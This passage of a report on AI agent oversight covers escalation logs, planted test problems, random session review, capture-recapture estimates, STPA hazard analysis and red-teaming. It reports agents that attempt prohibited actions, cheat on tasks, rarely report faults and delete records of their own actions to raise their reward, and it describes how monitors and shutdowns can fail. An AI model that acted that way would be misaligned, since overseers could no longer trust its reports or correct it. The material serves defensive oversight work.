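If entries of one type fall after a change, that type drops down the ranking and the developer moves on to the next one, so attention doesn't concentrate in one place as it does with patrols. But the developer may move on too early, because removing a dangerous tool and allowing its use without review can reduce the count by the same amount.

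The urn is also a poor model of block rules because a police officer can be in only one area at a time, while a block rule can check every action by every agent at once. It fits better where a company has to ration something, such as staff inspections, outside testing or an expensive monitoring model. Developers' time is limited too. If they keep adding monitors where there are already many log entries, the unmonitored parts of the system will keep producing few.

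### Keeping the log without rewarding anyone for it

A developer might reply that every useful metric is somewhat distorted. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) defends metrics as a way to measure systems and motivate people, and blames much of the damage they do on naive use. On this view, an escalation log is safe to use if it is one source among several and nobody gains by changing it.

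The evidence partly supports this. Gomez's agents reported faults accurately without being rewarded for it. Cursor also measured the amount of editing, which revealed the surplus questions.

Taking away rewards, however, deals mainly with deliberate gaming. Chance will still partly determine which type ranks first, and a new reporting form can change the count. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect of chance unavoidable with any inexact measure.

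Rewards are also difficult to keep out completely. Even a company that never sets a target for escalations may train its agents on users' reactions, and if prompts annoy users, the agents can learn to ask less. The company would have to check what its training rewards, keep escalation counts out of staff reviews, and compare the log with something that agents and teams can't easily influence. If prompts fell by half while random audits found as many oversteps as before, the agents would probably have learned to ask less.

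## Correcting the log and adding what it lacks

Random audits can show what an escalation log misses. A developer can also record more about each event, test how often agents report problems, and estimate the missing cases statistically. Some dangers have never come up in a company's own sessions, so finding them takes methods that don't depend on past events.

### Recording attempts and outcomes

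The easiest improvement is to record more about events the software already handles. Bouke proposes a minimum record with one row for each attempt an agent makes at a task. These fields matter most for choosing controls.

| Field | Why a developer needs it |
|---|---|
| Model, agent and task | To separate a change of model from a change in risk |
| Whether the agent could finish the task within its limits | To find impossible tasks |
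| Number of attempts allowed, and whether the agent knew it | To compare runs of different lengths |
| What happened at each attempt | To count completions, safe stops, blocks and oversteps separately |
| Whether an attempt to overstep succeeded | To separate the agent's behaviour from the strength of the controls |
| Whether the agent tried to stop, and whether the software let it | To find broken stop commands |
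| What followed an overstep | To learn whether anyone noticed or repaired the damage |

Recording attempts as well as successes can greatly change how often an agent appears to overstep. In one evaluation that Bouke cites, an agent tried a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. A developer who recorded only the successes would see an overstep rate of 12% and could easily conclude the agent was fairly well behaved.

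Each count also needs a denominator, which is the total number of attempts. Sixty blocked deletions are alarming if the agents attempted 100 deletions that month, but much less so if they attempted 10,000. The total has to come from the fuller record of tool calls.

Bouke's record covers what happened after an overstep, and a developer could also record what happens after an approval. If somebody approves a change and a colleague restores the old version from a backup two days later, the approval was probably a mistake.

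Few people record all this, even in research. None of the 102 evaluations in Bouke's audit published everything the method needs, and 79 didn't distinguish running out of attempts from failing. The evaluations also used 17 different units for an attempt, such as a tool call or a minute of running time. A company should pick one unit and keep to it so that its own figures stay comparable.

Adding fields to the log doesn't help with actions that the software never lists separately. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, gave an agent a tool for running scripts that could each contain many operations. The agent took 86% of its 1,283 actions through that tool, and the logs held only one call per script. Theodoro also cites a study in which agents deleted records of their own actions when this raised their reward, sometimes without being asked. Keeping the log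 where agents can't write to it prevents such deletions. Cryptographic seals can reveal later changes to an entry, but not that the software never wrote one.

### Planting problems with known answers

Even a detailed log doesn't give the reporting probability for each type of situation. A developer can measure it by planting situations of that type among the agents' ordinary tasks and counting how many produce an entry. If 40 of 200 planted password files lead to an entry, the reporting probability is about 20%. The developer should tag the planted cases so they don't inflate the real counts, and make sure no harm follows if an agent mishandles one.

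The documented faults in Gomez's experiment can serve as planted problems. The table shows how often each model filed a report when it had both the reporting tool and the policy against cheating.

| Model | Reports in 45 runs | Reporting probability | Weight per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 53% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 | 47% | 2.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 19 | 42% | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 16 | 36% | 2.8 |
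| Claude Fable 5 | 8 | 18% | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5 | 11% | 9.0 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 2 | 4% | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 0% | Undefined |

The weights in the last column come from inverse-probability weighting, which counts each entry as one divided by its chance of appearing:

estimated occurrences = number of entries ÷ reporting probability.

In the earlier example, weighting turns the 500 entries for unknown programs into 1,000 occurrences and the 200 for password files into 2,000, which puts the two problems in the right order. A company with several models should do the calculation for each model and add up the results.

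The corrected figures can still be very rough. Eight reports in 45 runs are consistent with a true reporting probability of about 9% to 31%, so 20 reports from Claude Fable 5 could represent between 64 and 215 faults. With Kimi, one more report would add 22.5 faults to the estimate.

Weighting fails when the reporting probability is zero. Gemini 3.5 Flash filed no reports, so its weight would be 1 ÷ 0. Its true reporting probability may be a little above zero, since it filed four reports in 45 runs when it had the tool without the policy. But even with a very large number as the weight, the estimate would be zero however many faults the model had met, because there are no entries to multiply.

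Running such tests is cheap, with Gomez's 720 runs with the reporting tool costing about $390 in model fees. Most of the expense is in preparing realistic problems and checking the results, and the company has to repeat the tests for each new model. The results may be wrong if agents can tell planted problems from real ones, and a developer can only plant the types of problem that somebody has thought of.

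### Reading sessions that produced no entry

Random review can turn up problems that nobody had thought of. The team takes a random sample of the sessions that produced no refusal, escalation or block, and checks each sampled session for harmful or unauthorised actions.

Suppose a company has 48,000 such sessions a month. Its reviewers read 600 of them and find an overstep in 6, or 1%, which suggests about 480 silent oversteps a month. Because this estimate is based on only six cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 180 to 1,000. The company still learns much more from this rough estimate than it could from the log.

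Rare events need much larger samples. By the rule of three, the team has to read about 3,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case of an event that occurs in 1 of every 1,000. At five minutes per session, that takes 250 hours. For an event that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, it takes 2,500 hours. Both figures double if the reviewers recognise only half of the cases they read.

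The team can save time by reading a larger share of the sessions in which a mistake would do more damage. If it reads 20% of the sessions that involve a live database and 1% of the rest, each case it finds counts as 5 in the first group and 100 in the second. Weighting is more reliable here than with agents' reports because the team chooses each session's probability of being read and can keep them all above zero.

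*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for deciding when to stop. It calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a type of failure nobody has seen yet. The team can check this limit after every session and stop once it is low enough. The usual confidence limits for the Good-Turing estimate don't allow for repeated checking, so a team that checked them after every session might stop too early.

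Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 real coding sessions from public projects. They had already identified 538 types of failure in these sessions with the help of AI judges. They set the limit at 10% and compared two ways of labelling the sessions.

| Labelling | Sessions needed | Checked labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every session gets a checked label | 3,045 | 3,045 |
| A cheap AI labeller, with random checks | 8,943 | 896 |

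The cheap labeller cut the number of checked labels by about 70%, but the team would need nearly three times as many sessions. Every real failure also needs some chance of being checked, or the labeller could miss a whole type of failure without anyone finding out. An AI judge supplied the checked labels in this experiment, so the reduction could differ with human reviewers.

A 10% limit is fairly loose, since up to one session in ten could still contain something new. It also counts all failures equally. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of sampling can bound the expected harm from unseen failures if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

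Privacy restricts random review more than cost does in some companies. Sessions can contain source code, customer records and passwords, and some customers won't let the developer read them. Those customers' sessions have no chance of review, so weighting can't make up for them, just as it can't for Gemini 3.5 Flash's missing reports. These customers may well include hospitals and banks, where a silent harm could be especially serious.

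A developer can give such customers tools to review their own sessions and share only the totals. It can also have an AI model remove names and passwords and show a reviewer only the steps in question. But reviewers often need the user's original request to judge whether an action was authorised, and that request may be the most private part of the session.

### Estimating a total from two overlapping records

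Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second group. If a fifth of the second group have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population. This is called capture-recapture, and it works for any two records that overlap:

estimated total = cases in the first record × cases in the second ÷ cases in both.

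In Gomez's 720 runs, monitoring found the fault in 275 runs and the agents reported it in 153, with 80 runs in both groups. Monitoring therefore found 52% of the faults that agents reported (80 of the 153). If it found the same share of all faults, the estimated total is 275 × 153 ÷ 80, or about 526.

Every run had a fault, so the true number was 720. Monitoring and reports together found 348, so both missed the fault in 372 runs. The estimate implied that they had missed it in 178.

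The estimate is too low because the two methods tend to catch the same cases. If they had worked independently, they would have overlapped in about 58 runs instead of 80. Some faults were easy to notice, while one lay entirely in tests that the agents couldn't see. Such differences can lower the estimate. Suppose there are 100 obvious faults and 100 obscure ones, and each method catches 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the obscure ones. Each method then finds 90 faults, 65 of which the other also finds, so the estimate is about 125 instead of 200.

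Differences between models can instead raise the estimate. Monitoring found the fault in 10% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, but the model reported it in 31% of the runs where it had the tool. For Claude Fable 5, the figures were 78% and 14%. If each model's faults show up mainly in one of the two records, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. A developer who doesn't know the true number can't tell which effect is stronger.

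Theodoro estimated the number of agent actions much more accurately by combining different kinds of records. The experiment replayed recorded agent sessions while the programs that forward log records failed and restarted. Two activity logs lost records in the same outages, and an estimate from those logs alone gave a 95% interval that contained the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs. When Theodoro added a record of the data and outgoing messages as they stood at the end of each run, the interval contained the true number in 269 runs. The estimate was then typically off by about four actions in runs of more than 300 actions. Theodoro had excluded 23 other runs after technical problems. If all of those count as failures, the share of runs in which the interval contained the true number falls from 97% to 90%.

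The end state helps because it misses actions that an agent later undid or overwrote, while the activity logs miss whatever happened during an outage. When both kinds of record miss the same actions, the method fails without warning. In one simulation, the logs lost records 20% more often for actions that also left no trace in the end state. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, although it was hardly wider than before.

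The developer therefore has to check the design of the logs, because the estimate itself doesn't show when something is wrong. Theodoro's conditions include having at least two logs that list every kind of action individually and linking records by exact identifiers. In one simulated setting, matching records by the action they describe instead of by identifier cut the success rate from 95% to 40%.

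Even a good estimate of this kind gives only the number of unrecorded actions, not how harmful they were. Twenty missing actions could all be harmless edits, or one could be the deletion of a database.

### Starting from possible losses

Hazard analysis begins with the losses a company can't accept and works back to how they could happen, so it can cover events that have never occurred. A common method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes in four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards, then map who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller gets. They then identify commands that could be unsafe and work out how each could come about.

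For the third step, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) gives four cases in which to check whether each command could cause a hazard: nobody gives it, somebody gives it, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and it lasts too long or stops too soon.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a coding agent inside a typical leading AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. One of their chains of reasoning follows.

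1. *Loss.* People lose control of the company's code or infrastructure.
2. *Hazard.* The safeguards don't match what the agent can do.
3. *Unsafe command.* The safety team shuts the agent down after it has already done damage.
4. *Cause.* The alert was stuck in a queue, or the team needed approval before it could act.

This leads to a requirement that a developer can test, such as shutting an agent down after an alert before it has time to do serious damage. The company might meet it by speeding up alerts or letting one person order a shutdown. An escalation log would record the late shutdown as one more block, which a developer might count as a success.

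Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods, one of which checks a company's plans for missing responsibilities. In published safety frameworks, they found someone with the authority to extend an AI system's use before an audit but no one with matching authority to cut it back.

The other method looks for ways ordinary work can lead to an accident without anything breaking. A company might remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, grant more and more exceptions, and keep the same number of reviewers while agents produce more code. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken all the controls at once. Frequency ranking could make this worse, because a rule against a rare disaster produces few entries and so looks like a good one to remove. Controls can also become outdated as soon as the company switches to a new model, if it keeps monitors tuned to the old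 one.

Feakins and colleagues argue that companies should look for hazards throughout a system's life, from design to retirement. They criticise AI safety arguments that rest mainly on not having found problems before release. They point out that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that test flights are only part of the evidence.

Hazard analysis lists possible hazards, and different analysts would produce different lists. Carlucci and colleagues haven't confirmed that their hazards occur in practice, and they chose not to rank them because ranking would require incident histories and figures on monitoring and reviews, which only the developers have. An escalation log can supply some of this information. For outside oversight, Carlucci and colleagues suggest that companies publish summary figures and give the full data to an auditor in confidence,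 because details such as which activity goes unmonitored could help an attacker.

### Red-teaming and incident reviews

In red-teaming, people or AI models deliberately try to make a system fail. This can reveal weaknesses that ordinary use would not, including ways for an agent to get around its controls on purpose. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) points out that red-teaming is often episodic, so a team may find a weakness in one version and never try the same attack on the next. The paper recommends turning findings into repeatable tests. A company also needs new attacks, as in Apollo's exercise with Anthropic, because repeating old ones shows only whether known weaknesses have been fixed. A successful attack shows that a failure is possible but gives little idea of how often it happens.

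Incident reviews start from harm that somebody has noticed. Bouke recommends that every report state whether the agent could have finished its task within its limits, whether it had a way to stop and used it, and what allowed the overstep to succeed. The report should also give the number of agents involved and the dates of the event, its detection and its disclosure. The time between the event and its detection shows how long the harm went unnoticed. If it was two months, the company probably needs better detection as well as a control for that action.

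A company with few incidents to review may be either safe or inattentive, and random review can help to tell which.

### Dividing the work

If all of these sources feed one list of jobs, jobs from the log will tend to get priority. A developer who wants to fix a prompt can point to 4,000 log entries from last month, while a colleague who worries about a database deletion may have one entry or none. A company can prevent this by reserving some engineering time for each source. A team of ten engineers might divide its time like this.

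| Engineers | Work | How to choose the next job |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Needless prompts, broken tests and other recurring faults in the log | Time saved, after reading a sample of the entries |
| 2 | Planted problems and random review | Situation types whose reporting probability is least certain |
| 3 | Controls for dangers found by hazard analysis and red-teaming | Expected harm prevented per dollar |
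| 1 | Incident reviews and the fixes that follow | How bad a repeat would be |

No published study supports a particular split, so these numbers are only a starting point. A company whose agents can move money should put more people on rare harms than one whose agents draft documents. The split should change with the findings. If random review keeps turning up the same silent harm, the company should move engineers to that problem. An incident that could happen again tomorrow should come before everything else.

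The sources are more useful together. Suppose hazard analysis lists deleting a live database as a possible loss, but the log has no entries for it. The team plants 60 requests in a test system where a careless agent would delete the wrong database. The agent asks first in 12 cases, deletes the right one in 30 and the wrong one in 18. The team now has good reason to build a block rule without waiting for a real deletion. After that, it can use the log to see how often the rule interrupts legitimate work, and random review to check whether agents have found another way to delete the data.

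A small company that buys its agents can't afford a team of ten for this. It could read 50 random sessions a month, which would give it about a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of anything that happens in 6% of sessions. It could also spend a day listing the losses it couldn't recover from and remove the agent permissions that make them possible.
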